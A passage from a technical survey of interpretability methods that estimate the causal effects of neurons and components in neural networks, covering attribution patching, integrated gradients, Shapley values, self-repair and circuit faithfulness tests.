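Kramár and colleagues' solution, GradDrop, runs L backward passes in a network with L layers, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates and rescales the result slightly. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the −9.9 gives an estimate of 10, so the unit no longer looks negligible.

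The test used Pythia-12B, an openly available language model, with a prompt about Barcelona and Spain patched from one about Beijing and China. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three most underrated neurons. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among units with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

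AtP* combines GradDrop with the attention repair. Kramár and colleagues recommend it for a single pair of prompts, but they recommend plain attribution patching for neuron scores averaged over many pairs. Cancellation depends on the prompt, so if plain attribution patching misses a neuron on one pair, it will usually detect that neuron on others.

Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates so that opposite effects on different prompts don't cancel. But the score they want is the absolute value of the average effect, so some neurons with a true score near zero get a high estimate.

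### Checking the shortlist and bounding what it missed

Such false alarms are easy to remove. After ranking the units by estimated effect, a researcher runs exact patching on the top ones and keeps those whose measured effect is also large. Units ranked too low are harder to catch, because finding them all would require exact patching of every unit.

Kramár and colleagues compared methods by the number of forward passes needed to find and confirm the units with the largest effects. They tested neurons and attention components separately in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching and its variants needed fewer passes than patching units in random order, in blocks or in random subsets. These attribution methods were only somewhat less effective on two unrelated texts than on matched prompts.

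These experiments tested the order of the estimates, not their size. Kramár and colleagues also worked almost entirely with noising. When they tried denoising attention components on indirect object identification, AtP* did notably worse, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

To bound what the shortlist missed, they patch random subsets of units. Each unit enters a subset with a small probability p, 1% or 3% in their experiments. For every unit n, they compute

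d(n) = average effect of subsets with n − average effect of subsets without n

If effects are additive, the other units contribute equally to both averages, so d(n) estimates the effect of n alone. The method scales because every run provides information about every unit.

They then ask whether any unit outside the shortlist could have an effect as large as some threshold θ. For each unit they compute

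t(n) = (θ − |d(n)|) / standard error of d(n)

and convert it to a p-value with Welch's test, which compares two averages without assuming that they are equally noisy. The bound uses the largest p-value among all the unlisted units. The smallest θ for which this p-value stays below 1% is a 99% upper bound on any missed effect. Kramár and colleagues demonstrated it with a shortlist of 1,024.

The bound depends on effects being roughly additive. In a model with 36,864 neurons, a 1% subset patches about 370 of them together, and a neuron's effect may be larger or smaller than when it is patched alone. If units interact only in pairs, the bias in d(n) is p times the sum of the unit's interactions with all the others. A smaller p reduces this bias but makes d(n) noisier, because each unit appears in fewer subsets.

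### Integrated gradients and conductance

Saturation misleads attribution patching because it uses the slope at one point. Integrated gradients, a method first developed for scoring inputs, averages the slope along the whole path between two values. For a single hidden unit with clean value a and counterfactual value a′, the formula is

IG = (a − a′) · ∫₀¹ M′(a′ + t·(a − a′)) dt

If only this unit's activation changes, the integral of the slope is the total change in M, so IG equals M(a) − M(a′), the exact drop under patching. For unit C, the slope is 4 for activations between 0 and 1, and 0 for activations between 1 and 6, so the integral is 4·1 + 0·5 = 4.

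In practice, people approximate the integral with a few sample points. With ten evenly spaced points from 0.6 to 6, only the first falls where C has any influence, and the estimate is 2.4. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) avoids sampling in networks built from piecewise linear functions such as ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The slope changes only at certain points along the path, so splitting the path at those points gives the exact integral. The study applied this method to network inputs and found the sampling error "surprisingly high".

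Computation time is a more basic problem with integrated gradients. With ten sample points, integrating along one unit's own path takes ten forward and ten backward passes, while an exact patch takes one forward pass. Integrated gradients therefore save time only if many units move along the path together and share the passes. But then each unit's gradient depends on the changed values of the other units, so its score is no longer the effect of patching that unit alone.

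Conductance is a version in which all the units move. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, blend the input gradually from a baseline x′ to the real input x and record how much of the output's change flows through a hidden unit h:

conductance(h) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h)·(∂h/∂xᵢ) dt

F is the network's output, the sum runs over the input's coordinates, and the derivatives are taken at the blended input x′ + t·(x − x′). Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, move the sum inside the integral and apply the chain rule, which leaves

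conductance(h) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h)·(dh/dt) dt

This is the formula for path integrated gradients on the hidden layer, along the path that the layer's activations trace as the input changes. That path is usually curved. Integrated gradients on a straight line between the layer's two end states replaces dh/dt with the constant a − a′ and evaluates ∂F/∂h at states on that line instead of on the curve.

These quantities differ in a small example. Let h₁ = x, h₂ = x² and y = h₁·h₂. As x goes from 0 to 1, both units and the output also rise from 0 to 1.

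| Method | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patch at x = 1, one unit set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight line, one unit moving | 1 | 1 |
| Straight line, both units moving | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The scores in the last two rows add up to 1, the total change in the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this property completeness, and it makes conductance suitable for dividing a prediction among the units of a layer. Patching measures the effect of changing one unit while the rest of the layer stays fixed, so its effects need not add up to the total change. For unit C, all the path methods give 4 because the invented network's output is a sum of separate terms.

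Dhamdhere and colleagues compared two scores with the effect of ablating filters in an image classifier, using 100 photographs. The correlation with ablation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for the product of gradient and activation. They regard the comparison as biased, since removing filters one at a time resembles taking a gradient. But on this evidence, the simpler product is the better estimate of what removing one filter does.

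Shrikumar and colleagues tested joint ablation instead, in a small network that reads handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of a layer's neurons that differed most from their values on a black image, and predicted the result by adding up the neurons' scores. In the first layer, the mean error was 457.9 for conductance with ten steps and 457.3 for a single gradient times the change in activation. In the second layer, the mean errors were 255.5 and 255.3. Conductance took 564 seconds and the single gradient took 14 seconds, though better batching would have narrowed the gap. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from this result, because a single gradient fails wherever units saturate.

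Arora and colleagues define integrated gradients for language-model neurons by changing one neuron at a time, but they report using ten backward passes. Ten passes can cover hundreds of thousands of neurons only if many neurons change together, so the scores may not equal the effects of patching each neuron alone.

They prefer RelP, which takes one backward pass. It treats the attention weights and the scaling factors that normalise each layer's input as constants. In the activation function x·σ(x), it holds σ(x) constant, which replaces the slope of the curve at x with the slope of the line from the origin to that point on the curve. Where two values are multiplied, as in a gated neuron, it halves the gradient so that each value gets half the credit. Its scores are designed to keep the same total from layer to layer, so they too divide up the output instead of estimating the effect of patching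 each unit.

### Second-order corrections

Another way to improve attribution patching is to keep one more term of the Taylor expansion. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the effect of a patch as

∇M·δ + ½·δᵀHδ

For a single neuron this is M′(a)·δ + ½·M″(a)·δ². The vector form also covers attention heads, whose activation is a list of numbers. Here ∇M is the vector of slopes, and the Hessian H is the table of all second derivatives. Computing all of H would take far too much compute, but differentiating the single number ∇M·δ gives the product Hδ with one extra backward pass.

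The same term provides a warning sign. Zhang and Wang's reliability score is

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2·|∇M·δ|)

the size of the correction relative to the first-order estimate. A value near 0 suggests that the straight line is adequate, while a value near 1 means that curvature could cancel the estimate or double it. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad.

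Zhang and Wang suggest computing R for every component and correcting only those with a high R. This saves little computation, because R already contains δᵀHδ, the term needed for the correction. R is more useful for choosing which components to evaluate with exact patching.

They tested both neurons and heads. The table gives median relative errors against exact patching.

| Component | Model | First-order error | After correction |
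|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, before activation function | GPT-2 small | 32.8% | 12.1% |
| | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Neurons, after activation function | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Attention heads | GPT-2 small | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.8% |

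Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from how the downstream network responds to the patch, not from the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. In three models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04).

For attention heads the conclusion is unsurprising, since the patched head outputs have no activation function of their own. For neurons, the table is evidence against it. Scoring a neuron after its activation function removes only the neuron's own curve from the approximation and leaves the downstream network unchanged. In Pythia-2.8B, this cuts the error from 35.4% to 6.2%. Zhang and Wang's local measure of curvature also omits the output's slope with respect to the neuron, which multiplies the activation function's curvature under the chain rule. The measure could therefore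 correlate poorly with the whole network's curvature even if the activation function caused most of the error.

The medians also understate attribution patching's error on the most important components. Across fourteen combinations of model and task, the average first-order error for the five most important heads ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correction lowered this error from 19.8% to 8.4% on indirect object identification, but only from 53.2% to 50.5% on factual recall. Zhang and Wang don't report this error for the most important neurons.

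On indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, the correction raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%. The patches there were so large that curvature at the starting point poorly predicted the rest of the path. Dividing the path into K steps and recomputing the slope and curvature at each reduces the theoretical error bound by a factor of K². Using five steps reduced the error to 18.0% in Pythia and to 3.5% on the Llama task.

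Cost raises the same difficulty as it does for integrated gradients. Correcting one unit by itself takes two backward passes, which is more work than patching it exactly, so many units have to share the passes. Zhang and Wang multiply H by the changes in all components at once and read off each component's part. For component i, that part is

δᵢ·(Hδ)ᵢ = δᵢHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σⱼ δᵢHᵢⱼδⱼ (for all j other than i)

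The first term involves only component i. The others describe its interactions with every other component that changes, and these interactions play no part when only one component is patched. In the example y = h₁·h₂, attribution patching at x = 1 already gives the exact effect of h₁, which is 1, but the shared correction would change it to ½. The correction still reduces the measured error on most of the tested tasks, so the interactions must usually be small or cancel out.

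### What a kink does to the correction

Zhang and Wang's error bounds assume that M has a continuous second derivative along the path. GeLU and SiLU, smooth activation functions common in language models, meet this condition, but unit C doesn't because its slope jumps from 4 to 0 at C = 1. Its curvature is zero everywhere else.

The second-order correction for C is therefore zero at both ends, so the estimates stay at 0 at the clean end and 24 at the counterfactual end. At the counterfactual end, the reliability score is 0/(2·24) = 0, the best possible value, even though the estimate is six times too large. At the clean end, the score is 0/0, which is undefined. Zhang and Wang treat any component with a first-order estimate of zero as unreliable, so their rule would at least flag the clean-end estimate.

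Smaller steps reduce the error slowly. Five steps from the clean end measure the slope at 6, 4.8, 3.6, 2.4 and 1.2, all above the kink, so the estimate is still 0. Ten steps give an estimate of 2.4, and twenty give 3.6. With K steps the error can be as large as 24/K, so it shrinks like 1/K rather than 1/K². ReLU networks have many such kinks, and a smooth function with a sharp bend can cause similar errors when the steps are longer than the bend.

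### Correcting estimates with a few exact patches

Exact patches need no assumption about smoothness, and they can improve estimates for unpatched units. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that on a single prompt, the estimation errors of many units tend to have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample of units chosen across the whole range of estimates. It adds the sample's median error to the estimate of every unmeasured unit, then uses the rest of the budget to patch the units with the largest estimates.

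The tests of Guided-AP used MLP neurons and 256 exact patches per layer. The comparison method used the same running time to check more of the largest estimates. Guided-AP's average error was lower than that method's by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B. In Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP also had a lower error than second-order corrections and single-unit integrated gradients at the settings tested.

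The sample has to be representative. When the median error came from the units with the largest estimates instead, the correction made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings. The correction also does little for a researcher who only wants to find the most important neurons, since both methods found nearly all of the top ten. Adding the same number to every unmeasured unit can't change their order unless the ranking ignores signs.

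Whether Guided-AP saves time depends on the task. On indirect object identification in Gemma-2-9B, checking the largest estimates took 2,416 patches and 16.4 seconds per layer to bring the total error below 1% of the total effect, while Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds. On subject-verb agreement, 32 patches and 0.4 seconds were enough without any correction.

A second version learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts, but it was tested only on attention heads. It cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall, but raised that error by 52% in one model on indirect object identification.

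### Choosing a method by budget

Exact patching needs one forward pass for each unit and input pair, so the total is the number of units multiplied by the number of pairs. If that many passes are feasible, exact patching is the best choice because it has no approximation error. For example, scoring 2,306 filters in a convolutional network on 500 pairs of images takes about 1.2 million passes, which is feasible if the network is small.

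If there is only enough compute for about three passes per pair, attribution patching is the natural method. It should cover as many pairs as possible and, for neurons, use values after the activation function. The scores produce a shortlist of units, but individual scores shouldn't be reported as measured effects.

If a few hundred or a few thousand passes are available, most should go to exact patches of the top-ranked units. A smaller share should go to units sampled across the whole ranking, to measure how large the errors are elsewhere and whether they are biased in one direction. If missing an important unit would be a serious problem, random-subset runs can bound the remaining units' effects, provided that effects are roughly additive. For a single pair of prompts, GradDrop is worth its extra backward passes.

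A second-order correction makes sense for attention heads and for neurons that a researcher has to score before the activation function. For neurons scored after the activation function, the correction reduced the error by only 2% to 7%, so exact patches are a better use of the same computing time. Exact patches are also safer for large changes, such as setting a unit to zero, and for ReLU networks. Conductance is the right method for dividing a prediction among the units of a layer, regardless of how much computing time is available.

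## Units that back each other up or act together

Suppose a network's output is y = max(D, E), the larger of two units' activations, and both are 1 on the current input. Setting only one of them to zero leaves y at 1 because the other is still 1, so each unit has a causal-effect score of zero. Setting both to zero lowers y by 1.

With y = min(D, E), the smaller of the two, the sum of the scores instead overstates the units' combined effect. Removing either unit lowers y by 1, so the scores add up to 2, but removing both also lowers y by only 1.

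Each of these scores correctly gives the effect of removing one unit from an otherwise intact network. But their sum is not the effect of removing both units, and a score of zero does not mean that the unit does nothing. The interaction between two units is the effect of removing both minus the sum of their separate effects. It is +1 for the maximum and −1 for the minimum.

### Sharing credit with the Shapley value

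In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Applying it to a network means removing the units one at a time in a random order and recording how much the network's performance drops with each removal. A unit's Shapley value is the average drop from removing it, taken over all possible orders.

For y = max(D, E), removing the first unit leaves y unchanged and removing the second lowers it by 1. Each unit is removed second in half the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. For y = min(D, E), the first removal lowers y by 1 and the second leaves it unchanged, so each unit again gets 1/2. The Shapley value divides the total fairly in both cases, but it doesn't show whether the two units can replace each other or depend on each other.

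Let V(S) be the network's performance when only the units in the set S are working. With n units, the value of unit i is

φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ [V(S with i added) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S of the other units, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of these sets that are the same size as S. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) shows that only this formula divides the whole performance among the units while meeting three conditions: a unit that never changes performance gets zero, two interchangeable units get equal values, and the values for a sum of two performance measures are the sums of the separate values.

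The exact calculation is impossible for a large network because n units have 2ⁿ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its mean, and they did not retrain the network. Three shortcuts made the calculation feasible:

- They averaged over a random sample of orders.
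- They stopped each order once accuracy fell below a threshold and counted the remaining removals as costing nothing. Removing about 10% of the filters at random is enough to break Inception-v3.
- They kept a confidence interval for each filter's value and went on sampling only the filters whose interval still contained the 100th-largest value. In a smaller network, this took 8.7% of the samples that plain sampling took, and the two sets of values had a rank correlation of 0.988.

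The calculation still took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. It went through about 3,000 removal orders and stopped most of them before 1,500 removals. That is about 4.5 million evaluations of 128 images each, although the paper gives a figure ten times as high.

Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Accuracy fell to chance after removing 30 filters chosen by Shapley value, or about twice as many chosen by conductance. Ghorbani and Zou also scored filters for four individual classes, such as "zebra". Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values for a class reduced performance on that class more than removing those with the largest effects when removed alone.

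Filters with negative values make performance worse. In a network that classifies faces by gender, removing the most negative filters raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. Ghorbani and Zou also scored Inception-v3's filters by how much each one helped an attacker who makes tiny changes to images. Removing 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 74% to 67%. They warn that an attacker who knew which filters were missing could design a new attack.

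Because the network breaks so early, Shapley values still give little credit to backups. Suppose the network stops working once 10% of its filters are removed. A filter with no backup gets credit whenever it is among the first 10% removed, which happens in 10% of the orders. A filter in a pair like D and E gets credit only if it is among the first 10% and its partner was removed before it, which happens in 0.1 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.5% of the orders. If losing both filters in the pair does as much damage as losing the filter without a backup, each filter in the pair scores a twentieth as much as that filter. It would score half as much if the network kept working throughout the removals.

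### When later layers compensate

When a component of a trained network is removed, later components can change their output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They compared two effects of each layer on the logit of the model's preferred answer. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to that logit while all later layers keep their normal outputs. The total effect is the change in the logit when the researchers replace the layer's output and let later layers respond.

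For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. It should be at least as large if removing a layer also damages the layers that depend on it. After the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suggested as the cause.

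In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the logit rose after the ablation.

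Some of this repair doesn't involve a backup at all. Before computing its logits, a transformer divides its final vector by a scaling factor proportional to the vector's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so the same division makes every other component's contribution larger. If S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, and nothing else responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

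For example, if the logit is 15, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that scaling may account for 30% of self-repair. They also show that the replacement value matters, since zero ablation can greatly change the vector's length. Zero-ablating one head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect was positive.

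Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to small sets of neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output. They found that the neurons differed between prompts and concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

Ahmad and colleagues disagree. They argue that compensating components oppose the ablated unit all the time, and that ablation merely takes away what they were opposing. They varied the one or two neurons that carry most of a model's true-or-false verdict, using the dose scale on which λ = 1 is a neuron's normal value and λ = −1 is its value on the partner statement. At each dose, they measured how much 81 later components supported the verdict. These included MLP neurons, coordinates of attention outputs, and directions computed from the weights. Between −1 and 1, they fitted a straight line for each component r:

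support from r = ownᵣ + γᵣ · λ

Here ownᵣ is the component's support at λ = 0, and γᵣ is the slope. A negative slope means that the component supports the verdict more as the upstream signal weakens. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components, and negative for 52 of those. As the researchers lowered the dose, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from opposing the verdict (−2.1) to supporting it (+3.9).

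Lines fitted to the components' responses at three doses predicted their responses at two doses in between, accounting for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This is good evidence that these components are not backups that switch on only when the upstream neuron fails, since the response of such a backup would stay flat and then rise. But the researchers had selected components whose weights promote or suppress words for "true" and "false", so the proportions may be different elsewhere.

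In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) also found opposition in ordinary runs. In five of seven language model families, each layer partly cancelled the previous layer's output. When they scaled up the earlier layer's output, the next layer's opposition increased roughly in proportion. GPT-2 didn't show this pattern, but some of the best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small, so cancellation between neighbouring layers can't explain all compensation.

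### Finding a backup

Some attention heads that take part in indirect object identification act as backups for others. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three main heads that copy the right name lowers the model's preference for that name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven together does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one alone.

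Gong and colleagues prove that scores measured one unit at a time in the intact network can miss a backup completely. A backup that is fully dormant and a unit that is irrelevant can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same single-removal effect of zero. They therefore remove a chosen set of components first and score every other component u by how much its effect grows:

score of u = effect of removing u after the set − effect of removing u from the intact network

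For y = max(D, E), removing D first raises E's effect from 0 to 1. If several units are removed first, the change in a candidate unit u's effect includes u's interactions with every combination of them. Each candidate still takes only two ablation runs.

They tested the score by measuring the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen head from the eight known backups above a randomly chosen other head. A useless score would get 0.5. Theirs got 0.941, while the best score from the intact network, the GradDrop version of attribution patching, got 0.665. When they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the result fell to 0.40, so the method has to start from the right heads. Without a shortlist, a researcher would have to test pairs of units, and Inception-v3's filters form about 148 million pairs.

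Researchers dispute whether these heads are really dormant. A dormant backup has a score of zero in the intact network, while a head that constantly counteracts the main heads has a negative score. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they tested in the same task followed their straight-line rule, all with negative slopes. On their account, a signed score in the intact network would already give some evidence of backup behavior.

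On either account, a small score for one unit shows that the network can work without that unit when everything else is in place. This justifies deleting that unit, but not deleting a hundred low-scoring units together. The unit may also still play a part in normal operation. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests that other parts of the network are compensating, though this check works best near the output, because early units act mainly through later layers.

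### Fitting scores to random ablations

Shah and colleagues ablate many components together and look for scores that predict the results. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), scores the components for one input at a time:

1. Ablate a random subset containing a fixed share of the components, such as 5%, and record the output. For classifiers, the output is the margin, the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class.
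2. Repeat this with tens of thousands of different subsets.
3. Fit a linear model by least squares: predicted margin = b + the sum of wᵢ over the components left in place.
4. Use the coefficient wᵢ as component i's score. It estimates how much the margin falls when the component is ablated.
5. Draw new random subsets and calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual margins.

They tested COAR on three image classifiers, one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and two trained on ImageNet.

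| Network | Components | Share ablated | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82,944 weight rows | 5% | 200,000 |

With 5% of ResNet-50's filters ablated, COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual margins. Adding up single-removal effects gave 0.34, the best result among four alternatives, which included conductance. COAR accounts for about 42% of the variance across subsets, and single removals for about 12%. Correlation ignores scale, so predictions that were all half the right size could still score 1. The printed formula for single-removal scores has the opposite sign to COAR's coefficients, which matters for anyone repeating the comparison.

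COAR has an advantage here because each test removes 1,136 filters together, while a single-removal score measures the effect of removing one component from an otherwise intact network. A COAR coefficient also includes a fraction of the component's interactions with all the others, as do the random-subset averages that Kramár and colleagues used to bound missed effects. Thousands of these small interactions can add up to a large correction.

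The predictions became somewhat worse when the test removed more components than the fitting runs had. On CIFAR-10, the correlation fell from 0.74 with 10% ablated to 0.70 with 12.5% and 0.68 with 15%. With only a fifth of the runs, COAR still predicted ResNet-50's margins better than single removals did. That took 20,000 runs, fewer than the 22,720 needed to remove each filter once.

Shah and colleagues' appendix reports correlations for other data and architectures. On the CIFAR-10 training images and six corrupted versions of the test images, the average correlations were between 0.6 and 0.8. The average was 0.65 for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 for a network with one fully connected layer. For a ResNet-50 trained further on chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.7 with 5% of filters ablated and 0.6 with 10%.

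In language models, the method did best when it ablated few components. For GPT-2 on short stories, where the components were 64,512 weight rows, the average correlation was 0.89 with 1% ablated, 0.85 with 2.5% and 0.83 with 5%. For Phi-2, a larger model tested on yes-or-no questions about a passage, the components were blocks of ten weight rows and the correlations were 0.66, 0.66 and 0.58.

All these tests fitted new scores to the images or texts they used. They show that the procedure works on corrupted images and in other architectures, but not that scores fitted on clean images remain accurate on corrupted ones.

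### Editing a network with the scores

To edit a network, Shah and colleagues compare each component's average coefficient on a small set of target examples, where the output should change, with its average on a small set of reference examples, where the output should stay the same. They divide the difference by its standard error. Ablating the components with the most negative results should raise the margin on the targets, and ablating those with the most positive results should lower it.

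| Aim | Components ablated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a pen mislabelled as a keyboard | 3 filters | Correct label |
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 filters | Accuracy on the class: 66% to 20% |
| Recognise waterbirds pictured on land | 210 filters | Worst group's accuracy: 64% to 83% |
| Recognise blond hair in men | 26 filters | Worst group's accuracy: 47% to 85% |
| Ignore a blue square planted in training images | 25 filters | Accuracy with the square: 37% to 84% |
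| Ignore misleading text added to a picture | 300 weight rows | Accuracy with the text: 51% to 89% |

Most of these edits hardly affected overall performance, but the one for blond hair lowered test accuracy by 5%. The edit against misleading text was chosen using artificial text, and it also raised accuracy on photographs of real text from 54% to 86%. Ten pictures of chain-link fences and 50 other pictures were enough for the forgetting edit.

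The edits provide stronger evidence that the scores are useful than the correlations do, because each edit removes a deliberately chosen set of units and most of the results come from new images. But the experiments don't compare these edits with edits chosen from single-removal scores, so they don't show that the regression was necessary.

### When a sum of scores must fail

A linear sum can describe two units only if

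output with both + output with neither = output without D + output without E

For y = max(D, E), y(1,1) + y(0,0) = 1 + 0, but y(1,0) + y(0,1) = 1 + 1. An additive formula would make these sums equal, so no choice of coefficients fits all four outputs, and even the best choice is off by at least 1/4 on some output. Four runs are therefore enough to check whether a pair of units is additive on a given input.

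Suppose D and E are in a large network and COAR ablates 5% of it at a time. E is removed in about 5% of the runs, and removing D matters only in those runs. D therefore gets a coefficient of about 0.05, and so does E. These coefficients predict a loss of 0.1 when both units are removed, but the true loss is 1. For y = min(D, E), each unit gets about 0.95, which predicts a loss of 1.9 instead of 1. The coefficients in both cases are close to the single-removal scores of 0 and 1, so COAR corrects very little for one strong interaction, though it corrects well for many weak ones.

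Ablating half of the components would give D and E a coefficient of 1/2 each, the same as their Shapley values. But the ResNets already lose much of their accuracy when 15% of their filters are ablated.

Shah and colleagues suggest replacing the linear model with decision trees or kernel methods, which can represent interactions. In a 2025 overview of representative methods, Zhang and colleagues list COAR as the only linear approximation for components and Neuron Shapley as the only method based on game theory. They list no second-order method for components. The second-order correction in *When Attribution Patching Lies* and conditional co-ablation have since addressed interactions, but neither directly replaces COAR. The correction relies on curvature near the normal activations, and co-ablation has to start from a known set of components. Gong and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include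 COAR.

The correlation on random subsets can also be high even when a pair of units interacts strongly. With 5% of components ablated, D and E are both missing in only about 0.25% of the subsets, so a large error on those subsets barely affects the correlation. But an edit or a pruning rule that removes low-scoring units may remove both. Anyone who plans to remove a particular set of units should therefore ablate that set and measure the result.

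## Testing whether a score predicts what the network does

A causal-effect score implies a prediction about what happens when someone changes the unit, so researchers can test it by changing the unit and recording the output. Some tests are much easier to pass than others, and this section covers them roughly from weakest to strongest. Most published results concern attention heads or edges, not single neurons.

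### Agreement with exact effects

If the scores are estimates, one can check them by patching some of the units exactly and comparing the results. Attribution patching's estimates match exact patching fairly well for neurons scored after the activation function. The sample should include units from the top of the ranking, because most units have almost no effect, and an average over all of them reveals little about the few with large effects.

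If a unit's score matches the measured effect of deleting that unit, the estimate is accurate, but it may still be the wrong quantity for the purpose. For example, suppose y = max(D, E), where units D and E have the same positive value on every input. Deleting either unit alone leaves y unchanged, so a score of zero is accurate for each, but deleting both changes y.

### Removing units in order

A deletion test removes units one after another in order of their scores, without putting any back. Removing the highest-scoring units first should change the output quickly, while removing the lowest-scoring units first should leave it steady for a long time. The lowest-first order catches the mistake with D and E, because it removes both early and y falls as soon as both are gone.

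A steep fall from the top is weaker evidence than it looks, since removing a component that every task depends on will ruin the task under study too. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, therefore use two measures. The first is the damage to the target task:

kill = (Y₀ − Y_S) / (Y₀ − Y_all)

Here Y₀ is the average logit difference in the intact model, Y_S is the average after patching the selected heads, and Y_all is the average after patching every head. The second measure subtracts the damage to other tasks:

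net = min(1, kill) − average over the other tasks of max(0, kill on that task)

Rankings of attention heads were tested on five tasks, including indirect object identification and two-digit addition. In Qwen3-1.7B, a ranking based on integrated gradients matched the best methods on kill (damage to the target task) for four of the five tasks. But its net score was negative on three, meaning that removing its top heads damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the target. Its top heads also overlapped more across tasks, with an average Jaccard index of 0.28, compared with 0.12 for exact patching.

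### Keeping only the selected units

A retention test replaces everything except the selected units. It is harder to pass by accident, because leaving out one indispensable unit can ruin the output. Bau and colleagues' 20 ski-resort units passed such a test within one layer.

Retention and deletion can still give different results for the same unit, just as denoising and noising can. With y = max(D, E), keeping only D preserves y, but removing only D does not change it. A selection should therefore be tested both ways.

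*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes four versions of the test that use a clean and a counterfactual input.

| Input | Patch | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Counterfactual values into the circuit | The model loses the answer |
| Counterfactual | Clean values into the circuit | The model recovers the answer |
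| Clean | Counterfactual values into everything else | The model keeps the answer |
| Counterfactual | Clean values into everything else | The model still fails |

The tests in the second and third rows both check whether the circuit is enough, but the third is stricter when the circuit is a set of edges. In the third test, every edge outside the circuit carries counterfactual values, so information about the clean input can reach the output only through the circuit. In the second, clean values inserted into the circuit's components can also travel along edges outside the circuit.

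### One circuit, many faithfulness figures

Researchers call the result of a retention test the circuit's faithfulness, and often express it as a percentage of the full model's performance. "Interpretability in the Wild" identified a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and reported that it recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. For this test, the researchers set components outside the circuit to their means, and did the same to circuit components at text positions where the circuit doesn't use them.

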